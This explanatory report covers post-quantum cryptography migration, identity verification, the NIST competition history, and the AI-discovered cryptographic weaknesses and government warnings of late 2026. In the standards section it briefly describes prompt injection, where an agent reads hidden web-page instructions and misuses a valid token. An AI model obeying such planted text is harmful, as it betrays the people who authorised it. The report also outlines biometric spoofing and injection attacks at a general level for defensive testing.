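Garrett gives a reason not to abandon old hardware hastily. He estimates that extracting a private key from a TPM security chip costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key inside the chip is still safer than a stronger key in an ordinary file, which malware could copy. Nobody has published the cost of breaking P-256, so Garrett can't say which is safer. Many of these chips can also use 2,048-bit RSA, but they sign much more slowly with it, which matters if a server needs a signature for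 every request.

Post-quantum passkeys were still experimental in December 2026. The FIDO Alliance had said in a 2024 white paper that it needed a migration strategy. *ML-DSA for Web Authentication* (Mitra, Chakkaravarthy and colleagues, March 2026) described how passkeys could use ML-DSA, but it was an Internet-Draft, which can still change. Intercede's *Passkeys, FIDO2 & WebAuthn* offers a demonstration server that accepts both classical and ML-DSA passkeys. On 3 November, YubiKey maker Yubico opened a trial of a new key with a different security chip, for testing only (*PQC Beta Program*). A bank could therefore prepare its databases and software, but it couldn't yet expect ordinary customers to register post-quantum passkeys.

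Besides the signature, *Passkeys in the post-quantum era* (Thiers, 2026) lists attestation and secure channels as parts that need to change. A secure channel protects the PIN sent from a computer to a security key, and the two devices currently set up the channel with elliptic-curve key exchange. Attestation is a manufacturer's signed statement of what kind of device holds a passkey. Ronacher describes how the Austrian government uses attestation to restrict its electronic identity service to approved hardware, which excludes passkeys held in software. Such a rule can make a system less agile, because nobody who uses the service can move to ML-DSA until the government has approved a device that supports it.

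### Replacing evidence about a person

For identity systems, the counterpart of crypto-agility is the ability to withdraw one kind of evidence and substitute another without locking people out. Several of the cryptographic mechanisms carry over:

| Cryptography | Identity checks |
|---|---|
| A label on each key names its algorithm | Each account's record shows which evidence the organisation relied on |
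| Applications ask a library to encrypt or sign | The app, branches and phone line all ask one internal service whether to accept a customer |
| An attacker has to break both algorithms in a hybrid | An impostor has to fake two different kinds of evidence for a sensitive request |
| Servers refuse an old algorithm | Every route refuses the old evidence, including account recovery |

Most organisations accept any one of several proofs of identity, which is less secure than requiring more than one. A customer can usually sign in with a passkey or, if that fails, use another method. Suppose an attacker's fake voice passes a bank's check 50% of the time, a fake face passes 10% of the time, and the two results are independent. If the bank requires both checks, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time. If it accepts either, the attacker succeeds 55% of the time. But requiring both also turns away more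 honest customers. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of them, the two together reject almost 10%.

A criminal can often force a downgrade without interfering with the network, by choosing "try another way" on the login page or telling the help desk that their phone is broken. The defence is also similar, in that the bank should decide in advance what evidence each request requires and not let the caller's story lower that requirement.

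Voice verification is fairly easy to replace. A bank can switch off its voice software centrally and ask callers to approve a prompt in its app, which signs the approval with a key on their phone. If 90,000 of its 100,000 voice customers have the app, the bank could move most voice customers quickly, but it would need another method for the other 10,000, such as a device that generates codes or a visit to a branch. The number of customers who already have a second way to verify their identity is therefore a good measure of how soon a bank could drop the first.

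Remote face checks are harder to replace because they often happen before the customer has any relationship with the bank. Reading a passport's chip is a strong substitute for inspecting a photograph of the passport, but it does not show who is holding the phone, so a thief could use a stolen passport. Germany's electronic identity card also requires a PIN that only its owner should know. In countries without such a card, the bank may have to meet the applicant in person.

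A bank that opens 2,000 accounts a day and spends 20 minutes meeting each applicant in person would need about 667 staff hours a day, or nearly one full-time employee in each of 100 branches. Few banks keep that much spare capacity, so a bank that wants to be able to drop remote face checks should find out beforehand how many applicants its branches could handle. It could also reserve in-person meetings for the riskiest cases.

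**Account recovery** is the hardest part to replace, because the replacement has to work for someone who has lost their usual credential. The best substitutes are those the customer set up earlier, such as a second passkey or a printed recovery code. Passkeys that a password manager copies between devices also reduce the number of people who need recovery, but none of these measures helps a customer who made no preparations. NIST accepts copied passkeys at the second of its three levels of authentication strength, and passkeys that stay on one device can reach the third, as the FIDO Alliance notes.

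Organisations tend to keep old ways into an account even where good replacements exist. In October 2026 passkeys were still mainly a secondary way to sign in (McConvey, 2026, *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability*). Valsorda expects the average website to keep resetting passwords by email. That may be sensible for a website with little to protect, but a bank that adds passkeys and keeps email resets has added a stronger option without becoming able to remove the weaker one.

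### A face has no equivalent successor

Once cryptographers have tested ML-DSA in public, a bank can use it in place of ECDSA and leave the rest of its login process much as it was, because the two algorithms do the same job. A bank that checks a customer's face or voice at login has no such replacement for either.

Switching from a face to an iris or a fingerprint is not much of an improvement. A person has only a few usable features, and all of them can be copied. A bank that checks any of them remotely has the same problem, because it receives data from a device that an attacker may control. Researchers have proposed "cancellable" biometrics, in which software scrambles a template with a secret setting before storing it. If thieves steal the template, the organisation can change the setting and enrol the customer again. This protects against the stolen template but not against a convincing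 fake of the face, since the software would scramble the fake just as it scrambles the real face and find a match.

A key is hard to imitate, but it shows only that someone controls a particular device or password manager, which a customer can lose, lend or hand over under threat. A face connects a person to an existing record even if they have prepared nothing and are carrying nothing. A bank that stops accepting faces remotely gives up that ability. A customer whose house has burned down may have no phone, passport or recovery code, and the bank would have to meet them in person or rely on someone who already knows them.

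## How standards are tested and agreed

A bank that adopts ML-DSA doesn't have to judge the mathematics, because cryptographers had almost seven years to attack the algorithm in public before NIST made it a standard. When the same bank buys a face check, it usually has only a vendor's brochure and one laboratory's test result to judge it by. Identity testers could copy much of what cryptographers do, but they don't have a fixed target like the one a cryptographic algorithm has to meet.

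### The NIST competition

NIST asked for comments on its proposed rules in August 2016. In December it invited algorithms from "any interested party", in *Announcing Request for Nominations for Public-Key Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* (NIST, 2016). It received 82 by the deadline in November 2017 and accepted 69, according to Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022), in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*. NIST posted these online for anyone to attack, then narrowed the field in rounds:

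| Date | Step | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round | 69 candidates |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 candidates |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 candidates |
| July 2022 | First selection | 4 chosen, 4 others kept for further study |
| August 2024 | First standards | 3 published |
| March 2025 | End of the fourth round | 1 more chosen |

NIST's staff and outside researchers looked for weaknesses throughout the evaluation. Designers could make small repairs between rounds but could not submit a new design. NIST gave most weight to security, then to speed and size, then to qualities such as simplicity.

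NIST defined what would count as breaking an algorithm before anyone submitted one. Under its *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, an attacker may obtain signatures on up to 2^64 messages of their choice, and breaks the signature scheme if they can then forge a signature on any other message. NIST also set five security levels. At the lowest, any successful attack must take at least about as much computation as finding an AES-128 key by trial, which NIST estimated at 2^143 elementary operations on an ordinary computer.

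Breaking AES-128 with a quantum computer is estimated to take 2^170/*D* operations, where *D* is the longest sequence of operations the attacker can run one after another. If *D* is 2^40, about a year's work for the machines engineers then envisaged, the attack takes 2^130 operations, far more than the 2^64 implied by the 64-bit strength that Mothukuri and Parizi give for AES-128. The quantum speedup depends on a very long unbroken computation, so an attacker who splits the search among many machines loses much of the benefit.

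### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, first published by its designers in 2005, was one of three finalists for digital signatures. Its security depended on the difficulty of solving large systems of quadratic equations. During the third round, a new attack cut the estimated strength of its versions by 20 to 55 bits. Then, in early 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM Research in Zurich found a much faster attack. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* reports that it recovered the private key of the smallest version in 53 hours on average, using a standard laptop.

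NIST dropped the signature scheme Rainbow. Larger keys could have restored its security, but they would have made it less efficient than Oil and Vinegar, the simpler scheme it was based on, according to IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop*. In a later competition, NIST advanced a version of Oil and Vinegar, called UOV, as one of nine signature candidates, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

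SIKE, a key-establishment method, failed even more suddenly. NIST kept it for further study on 5 July 2022, and less than four weeks later the Belgian researchers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that needed only one core of an ordinary processor. Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU* identifies the processor as an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2, a server chip that went on sale in 2013. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that the attack took less than an hour against the smallest version of SIKE and about 20 hours against the largest.

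A SIKE private key is a secret path from one elliptic curve to another. The public key contains the destination curve and the places where the path sends two known points, which the other party needs to complete the exchange. Researchers had long worried about this extra information. Castryck and Decru showed how to combine it with a theorem from 1997 to test guesses about the path a step or two at a time. The path in the smallest version has 137 steps, with about three choices at each. Trying every path would take about 3^137 attempts, but testing it in stages takes a few hundred.

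Both breaks came late, but they count as successes of the process because they came before organisations depended on the algorithms. An attacker who privately found either flaw once the algorithm was in passports or web browsers could have exploited it for years. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on some real web connections in 2019, but they paired it with a classical algorithm that still protected the traffic. HAWK was also only a candidate when Claude found a weakness in it.

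The breaks also suggest that the remaining algorithms could be broken. By August 2022, researchers had found devastating attacks on three of the 15 third-round algorithms: Rainbow, SIKE and a signature scheme called GeMSS. All three had passed the first two rounds. Nobody can calculate the risk of a similar break in ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but it is probably well below one in five because cryptographers had examined the lattice schemes especially closely.

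### A backup that uses different mathematics

In 2022 NIST chose only one method of key establishment, ML-KEM, so a single breakthrough against the lattice problem it relies on could have left no usable standard. NIST kept four other candidates for further study, all based on different problems, and chose one of them, HQC, in March 2025. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice.

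HQC uses error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair errors introduced in transit. The sender deliberately adds so many errors that nobody can recover the message without the private key. The receiver uses that key to remove enough of them for the code to repair the rest.

HQC's closest rival, BIKE, used a similar idea and sent less data. Both schemes occasionally fail to decrypt a valid message, and an attacker who observes enough failures may learn something about the private key. Estimates of HQC's failure rate had been stable for years. Those for BIKE had been wrong before, and during the fourth round researchers were still finding attacks that exploited the errors. NIST chose HQC, the better-understood design, even though its messages were larger.

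In its smallest version, HQC's public key and wrapped secret together take 6,746 bytes, compared with 1,568 for ML-KEM. That would make HQC an inefficient replacement, though much better than none. It is also not ready to use. In March 2025, NIST expected to publish a draft in about a year and the final standard in 2027, but its *News and Updates* listed no draft as of 27 October 2026. SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* advises organisations not to wait for HQC before they migrate.

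### How Dual_EC_DRBG lost public trust

NIST has also approved an algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, that it later had to remove. The algorithm came from the National Security Agency and was one of four methods NIST published in 2006 for generating the unpredictable numbers that programs need to create keys.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. At each step it computes *sQ*, outputs most of the digits of the result, and replaces *s* with a number derived from *sP*. Someone who knows a number *a* for which *P* = *aQ* can take one output, guess the few missing digits to recover *sQ*, and multiply by *a*. Since *a*(*sQ*) = *sP*, they can then derive the generator's next secret and predict everything it produces afterwards, including keys. Whoever chose the points could have picked *a* first, while an outsider who sees only *P* and *Q* would have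 to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find it.

John Kelsey, who worked on the standard at NIST, recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that members of a banking standards committee noticed this possibility while working on the method, but it "didn't seem like a real threat". At least one company had already built a product with the original points, so the committee kept them and allowed others to generate their own. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody did. The committee's documents were not public, which made it hard to get comments from academics.

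Researchers described the trapdoor in Dual EC at an open conference in 2007. NIST advised everyone to stop using the method only in September 2013, after news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks strongly suggested that the NSA had put the trapdoor there deliberately. NIST dropped the method from a new draft in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (NIST, 2014), and finished the formal revision in 2015 (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015). The method was also slower than its alternatives and its output was less random (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), so users had gained little in return for the risk.

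The post-quantum competition avoided most of these faults by publishing its candidates and the reasons for each choice. Outsiders can check an attack or design only if it is published. They have to take the AI-found weaknesses behind the warnings of December 2026 on trust because those are secret.

### What made the competition work

NIST had stated a security target, so everyone could recognise a break. Rainbow's smallest version was supposed to withstand 2^128 operations, so Beullens's attack, which took 53 hours on a laptop, clearly broke it. Attackers also had good reasons to publish. Beullens's paper won an award at a leading conference, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving one SIKE puzzle, which Sutherland solved in under five minutes with Castryck and Decru's code.

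Basing standards on different mathematical assumptions limits the damage when an attack succeeds. The attack on Rainbow could not affect ML-DSA, because the two use unrelated mathematics. But each extra standard adds work, which is partly why NIST declined to standardise Classic McEliece, a well-studied scheme whose public keys take at least 261,120 bytes.

Programmers also need test vectors, which are published inputs with their correct outputs. If a new implementation of ML-DSA gives a different output, it contains a mistake. But test vectors can't show that the algorithm itself is secure. In 2014 NIST directed buyers to a list of tested products that included Dual_EC_DRBG. The trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG was part of the algorithm, so a product could pass every test and still have it.

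Finally, someone has to be able to withdraw approval of an algorithm. When NIST withdrew its support for Dual_EC_DRBG, it told vendors to choose another random number generator without waiting for the final text of the revised standard. Federal agencies have to use approved cryptography, so vendors that sold to them had a strong reason to comply.

### What identity standards test

Identity standards cover a wider range of things than cryptographic ones, and their authors have different attackers in mind:

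| Standard | What it covers | Attacker | Main versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63 | How an organisation proves and checks identity | From password guessers to skilled impostors, depending on the level | 2017, 2025 |
| FIDO and W3C passkey standards | Whether products follow the protocol and protect the key | From a remote phisher to a thief with laboratory equipment | W3C: 2019, 2021, with a third in development since |
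| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | How often a biometric system accepts a fake shown to its sensor | Someone with a photograph, mask or screen | 2017, 2023 |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Whether a system detects injected biometric data | Someone who bypasses the camera | 2024 |
| Agent identity | How an agent shows who authorised it and for what | Thieves of credentials and people who manipulate agents | Mostly drafts |

SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, mainly describes what an agency should do at each of three assurance levels, and refers to other standards for product tests. Revision 3 appeared in June 2017, a few months before the word "deepfake" came into use. It required biometric systems used for login to accept no more than one impostor in 1,000, and revision 4 tightened this to one in 10,000. Both limits refer to "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger. The voice system that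 Hong and colleagues tested met the stricter limit and still accepted many cloned voices, so a buyer needs a separate test result for fakes.

NIST sometimes changes its rules between full revisions. Revision 3 ruled out login software that copied private keys between devices, which excluded the passkeys that most people were starting to use. In April 2024, more than a year before revision 4, NIST issued a short supplement that allowed them under certain conditions.

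For passkeys, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) specifies how browsers and websites communicate, and the FIDO Alliance specifies how a computer communicates with a security key. FIDO also certifies products. It tests whether a device responds correctly to valid and malformed messages, and it requires vendors to show that their products work with others. FIDO separately grades how well a device protects its private key. The lowest grade mainly covers remote attacks such as phishing, while the highest covers attacks by someone who has the device and can probe its chip. FIDO can withdraw a certificate, and it publishes a list that websites can use to identify models with known flaws.

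Laboratories test liveness detection using ISO/IEC 30107-3. They make several types of fake, present each one many times, and report the share of each type that the product accepts and how often it rejects real people. The standard describes how to run the test but sets no pass mark, so two products can both be "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" even if one accepts many more fakes. ISO doesn't certify products, so it has no certificate to withdraw when a new kind of fake appears.

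CEN published a European technical specification on injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and ISO has begun work on an international version. A tester has to consider both how the attacker gets data into the system, for example through a virtual camera, and what they inject, such as a face swap. A product may detect every common virtual camera but accept a good face swap from an altered phone, so a test that uses only one route can make the product look more secure than it is.

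Standards for AI agents are less settled than those for post-quantum cryptography. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how existing standards for logins and permissions could apply to agents. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet protocols, is drafting standards for the credentials that programs present to one another. An agent's token should show who authorised the agent, what it may do and when the permission ends, and a signature can protect this information from alteration. But the agent may read a web page containing hidden instructions and then misuse a valid token, an attack known as prompt injection. Testers can check the token against a cryptographic standard, but they can measure the agent's resistance to prompt injection only against attacks they already know.

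### Fixed targets and dated tests

NIST's cryptographic target sets a fixed minimum amount of computation for "any attack", including those that nobody has invented. Faster computers make each operation cheaper, but planners can allow for that. If the cost of an operation halved every two years, 2^143 operations would cost as much in 20 years as 2^133 do today, which is still unaffordable.

Suppose a laboratory runs a liveness test by presenting one type of mask to a product 150 times, and the product rejects it every time. If the true acceptance rate were 2%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.98^150), so the true rate is probably lower. The result is useful evidence about this mask as these testers used it, but the buyer can't use it to estimate how often the product would accept a face swap released the following year.

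Confidence in cryptography also depends on experience. IBM Research argues that the only way to gain confidence in an algorithm is for many capable researchers to attack it and fail. The security target is fixed, but researchers can wrongly believe that an algorithm meets it, as they did with Rainbow. Failed attacks remain informative for longer in cryptography than in identity checking. ML-DSA will be the same algorithm in 2030, so every attack that failed in 2020 will still fail unless someone improves it. An identity check that stopped the fakes of 2020 may not stop those used in 2030, because fraudsters will have changed their methods.

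Some evaluators try to keep biometric test results useful for longer by rating the effort an attack requires. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, they score the time, expertise and equipment an attacker needs. This is more informative than a simple pass, but AI can reduce the time, expertise and equipment required. Swapping faces in live video once took specialist skills, for example, but people can now download a program to do it. An old rating may therefore greatly overstate the difficulty of an attack, even if it was accurate when issued.

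Organisations can revise passkey standards slowly because passkeys rely on cryptography, and the standards already have a way to specify another signature algorithm when researchers weaken one. Liveness results have no such protection, and the standard they are based on went six years between editions.

### How often to test

Continuous testing makes sense because results go out of date quickly. NIST already does something close to this for face matching. Since 2017, developers have been able to submit software to an ongoing evaluation, and NIST updates the published results as new entries arrive. A similar programme for liveness detection could add new fakes every few months and give each result an expiry date. A vendor whose product passed in January but failed in June would have to fix it or lose its listing.

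Haste is risky, though, as the post-quantum competition shows. During the third round, researchers found a flaw in the security proof of SPHINCS+, the design that became SLH-DSA, and its designers corrected it. Others found two attacks on versions intended to provide the highest level of security, and the repair for the first did not stop the second. If NIST had standardised the design in 2020, implementers would have built those errors into products. If NIST had chosen SIKE in early July 2022, it would have had to withdraw that choice within weeks.

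Frequent biometric tests can also mislead buyers. If one product accepts none of 150 fakes and another accepts two, a ranking would put the first ahead, even though the difference may be luck. A bank that changed supplier after every quarterly ranking would spend a lot of money reacting to chance, and each change would risk new mistakes.

Faster committees also give more influence to companies that can afford to send staff to every meeting. In identity testing, these companies often sell the products being tested. They know a lot about attacks, and tests would probably be worse without their help. But a vendor that sells virtual-camera detection benefits from a test that uses many virtual cameras and few altered phones. The interested party can also be a government agency, as it was with Dual_EC_DRBG. Federal employees did most of the work on that standard, and few outsiders could see the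 original committee's discussions.

These objections apply much more strongly to rewriting a standard than to updating the attacks in a test. A committee can take several years to agree on the definitions, the minimum number of attempts and the way laboratories report errors. Meanwhile, a public laboratory that sells no identity products can update the fakes used in the test every few months. Guidelines like SP 800-63 could then require a passing result from the past year, so an agency would not have to wait eight years for a revision that covers the latest attack.

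The laboratory would have to keep each new set of fakes secret until it had finished testing, or vendors would train their products to recognise those particular files. If it never published the fakes, outsiders could not check whether the test was fair, but publishing them immediately would give criminals a collection of fakes that work. Researchers who find software flaws usually tell the vendor first and publish after a fixed delay, often 90 days. The laboratory could likewise publish the scores immediately and the fakes once vendors had had time to respond.

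## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography itself

In 2026, researchers at AI companies used their models to find previously unpublished weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The post-quantum migration had prepared for attacks by quantum computers, so these discoveries test how far preparation for one threat helps against another. Some of the results are public and anyone can check them, but the ones behind the government warnings of December are secret.

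### The public results

In August Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found the flaw in HAWK, the candidate for an additional signature standard. HAWK was attractive because its signatures can be as short as 555 bytes, less than a quarter the size of ML-DSA's. Its private key is in effect a square table of whole numbers, *B*, and its public key is the product of *B* and a copy of *B* with the rows and columns swapped. An attacker has to recover *B* from that product. This can be done by hand for a two-by-two table, but the table in the smaller of HAWK's two main versions has 1,024 rows. Claude's discovery made recovering *B* much easier.

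Like Rainbow and SIKE, HAWK was only a candidate, so the discovery did no damage. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on different lattice problems, so a flaw in HAWK would not necessarily affect them.

In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic posted its own refutation. The hypothesis stated that the work of solving 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one sets *n* true-or-false switches so that a long list of conditions all hold, must grow in the worst case as 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero. The exponent in the new algorithms grows more slowly than *n*, but the work can still be enormous. Suppose the exponent is *n*/log₂*n*. Even if someone could write the search for an AES-128 key as a puzzle with only 10,000 switches, solving it would take about 2^750 steps, while trying every key takes 2^128. The refutation removes the support for some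 theoretical results, including arguments that certain lattice problems must take exponential time. But cryptographers set the key sizes of RSA, elliptic curves and ML-KEM by how much work the best known attacks take, not by this hypothesis. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standardised system.

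Anthropic's next result, on 30 November, concerned "structured" lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. In these lattices, a short list of numbers, shifted and repeated, fills in a much larger table. The repetition keeps keys small. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a public key of 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 bytes for the smallest version of FrodoKEM, which uses an unstructured lattice. Cryptographers already knew that the repetition might give an attacker a shortcut, and Anthropic's unreleased models found a theoretical one.

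Outside cryptographers saw no threat to systems in use. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes that the attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. He thinks it may be important for showing that structured lattices are weaker than unstructured ones. Valsorda finds the result reassuring because it suggests that the AI companies have been attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this is the best they could do. His inference is reasonable, but it covers only the models of late 2026 and what the companies have chosen to publish.

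### The warnings of December

Two days later the US government issued a warning to the general public and a more urgent one to the owners and suppliers of national security systems. In the public statement, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their migration at once, and called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat". It gave priority to firmware signatures, which let a device check its own software, and to the keys built into hardware. It also told buyers to make sure systems have enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

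The two messages are compatible. An attack costing millions of dollars per key would not threaten ordinary shoppers, but it would worry an agency that, as Bellovin notes on SMBlog, wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the NSA's call. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, however, referred organisations to its 2025 timetable and still recommended a measured approach for most of them, according to Hurst.

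On 3 December NIST urged everyone to accelerate their migration and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). But Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, noticed that NIST's statement of confidence covered only the research Anthropic had reported, which appears to mean the lattice papers. NIST named no algorithm and did not seem to address the secret findings.

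Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) filled part of this gap on 5 December, reporting that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptography that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics, not the software. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies now plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

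That was the latest technical disclosure as of 7 December. The companies and agencies had not said which algorithms were affected, how much an attack would cost or whether anyone had carried one out on a full-size key. Outsiders cannot test the official assessment of the danger. The companies' new deadline is still some evidence of how serious it is, because they know what they found and speeding up a migration is expensive.

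### The dispute over 256-bit elliptic curves

The statements suggest that the weakness is in a public-key algorithm, which on the internet mainly means RSA or elliptic curves. Post-quantum cryptography replaces public-key algorithms, so a call to adopt it faster would make little sense if the weakness were in a cipher like AES.

Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, argues that the weakness is in elliptic curves of about 256 bits. His main evidence is the NSA advisory's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. It therefore covers P-256 and Curve25519, which together secure most web connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum key exchange. It also includes pairing-based cryptography, a more specialised technique that mostly uses equally exposed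 curves. RSA is not on the list, and the advisory even allows 2,048-bit RSA keys where older equipment needs them.

Valsorda also infers that the attack is classical. A better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a large advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies mentioned no such advance.

Hurst, who has worked on several of these migrations, is not convinced by this reading. The agency had already recommended P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits in older guidance, so he thinks both would have appeared in the advisory even if nobody had found a new attack. His simpler explanation for the urgency is that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly it changes its own systems. Some cryptographers also suspected a secret attack when the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms in 2015, but none became public.

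Other people have since added evidence of mixed quality, which Soghoian collects:

- Bruce Schneier added a note to his post of 3 December saying that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.
- Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.
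- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories, and calls the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency.

Valsorda is probably right that someone has weakened these curves, though it is unclear how badly. The best evidence may be Google's decision, the day after the advisory, to drop certificate authorities' P-256 keys from Chrome but keep P-384 and RSA. Hurst's explanation accounts for the NSA's list, but not for why a browser maker would single out P-256 at such short notice. Google could have been reacting to the same public documents as everyone else, but it was also one of the companies doing this kind of research.

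Schneier's caution about the word "broken" is important here. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps, and cryptographers would call the curve broken if anyone found an attack that took noticeably fewer. A million processors, each performing a billion steps a second, would need about 40 million years for an attack of 2^100 steps, 38 years for one of 2^80 steps, and two weeks for one of 2^70 steps. All three would break P-256 in the academic sense, but only the 2^70-step attack would let an attacker forge a bank's certificate soon.

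The same arithmetic shows how an attack could endanger P-256 and spare P-384. Known attacks on a good *n*-bit curve take about 2^(*n*/2) steps. If a new attack took 2^(*n*/3), breaking P-256 would take about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128, which a wealthy government might one day afford, while breaking P-384 would take 2^128 instead of 2^192. The 2^(*n*/3) figure is hypothetical, but it illustrates why cryptographers like large safety margins. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, a short post from October, Schneier (2026) gave such margins as his reason for being more optimistic than the cryptographer Matthew Green, who feared that AI would vastly outperform people at breaking ciphers.

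Bellovin also concludes on SMBlog, from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA, that AI has made no progress on factoring. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the NSA might tolerate RSA for a while even if it had doubts. If it told everyone to abandon elliptic curves and RSA at the same time, many of them would have nothing their equipment could run.

### Why a classical attack makes signatures urgent

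Planners put key establishment ahead of signatures because attackers could record traffic immediately but could forge nothing until they had a quantum computer. A classical attack removes the second half of that reasoning:

| | Quantum attack | Classical attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A large, reliable quantum computer | The method and enough ordinary computers |
| Public warning | Some, from progress in building the machines | Possibly none |
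| Would a longer key of the old kind help? | Very little | Perhaps, for a time |
| When forged signatures become a danger | Once such a machine exists | Once anyone has an affordable method |

If Valsorda is right, an attacker with the method could impersonate a server or sign a malicious software update without waiting for new hardware. Because the method is only information, someone could steal it, or find it independently as two companies apparently did with related discoveries, and then run it on rented computers. The threat date could pass without outsiders noticing.

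Protecting traffic that attackers could record now and decrypt later has become more urgent too, since they may be able to read it much sooner than planners assumed. Valsorda still puts this first, and so does Hurst. It is also easy for most organisations, because current software widely supports the common hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, which combines a Curve25519 exchange with ML-KEM.

Signatures then need most of the effort, and comparing what an attacker gains from breaking each key suggests where to begin. Suppose breaking one P-256 key costs $1 million. For that price, an attacker could read one recorded web connection, since modern connections use fresh keys, or enter one customer's account by breaking its passkey. But many companies let staff sign in to dozens of applications through a single login service, which issues a signed token for each visit and publishes its public key so that the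 applications can check the tokens. For the same $1 million, an attacker could break that key and sign in to every application as any employee until the company replaced the key.

An identity team should therefore start with the keys that many people or machines depend on, such as those that sign login tokens, staff certificates and software updates. Login services can often change their signing key within a day, because applications fetch the new public key automatically. A key built into a door controller may take years to replace, which is why the NSA singled out hardware.

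The choice of replacement has changed as well. Moving from P-256 to P-384 may give several years of protection against a classical attack on the smaller curves. A planner in early 2026 would have called the move a waste of effort, because it hardly helps against a quantum computer. Valsorda advises using ML-DSA wherever possible, RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384 where it is not, and 2,048-bit RSA as a last resort. He warns that all the older options are only stopgaps, because attacks improve. Administrators who reach servers by SSH already have a post-quantum option, since OpenSSH 10.6 supports keys that combine ML-DSA with Ed25519, the signature scheme of the Curve25519 family.

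### Private briefings and paused research

Anthropic and OpenAI took their findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's since November. The report relies on two anonymous sources, and the NSA did not comment.

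The same sources said the NSA is considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

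The case for secrecy is that a cryptographic weakness takes much longer to repair than a software bug. Researchers often wait 90 days before publishing a bug, but replacing the internet's digital signatures would take far longer. US intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' results, according to an Axios report quoted in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide how this work proceeds. Mowshowitz agrees that someone has to decide and that the government is best placed to do it.

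Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies will do the research that American ones cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He also wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak, and wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak publicly for the government. As he understands it, those who know the details are currently sworn to secrecy. He worries that people working from rumours will rush their upgrades and take down important systems.

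Several others share at least part of this view. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave American consumers and the government more exposed. Writing about Anthropic's lattice work two days before the NSA's warning, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2026) argued that cryptography improves because people make disruptive discoveries, so "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers". When Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to restrict their models, they also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

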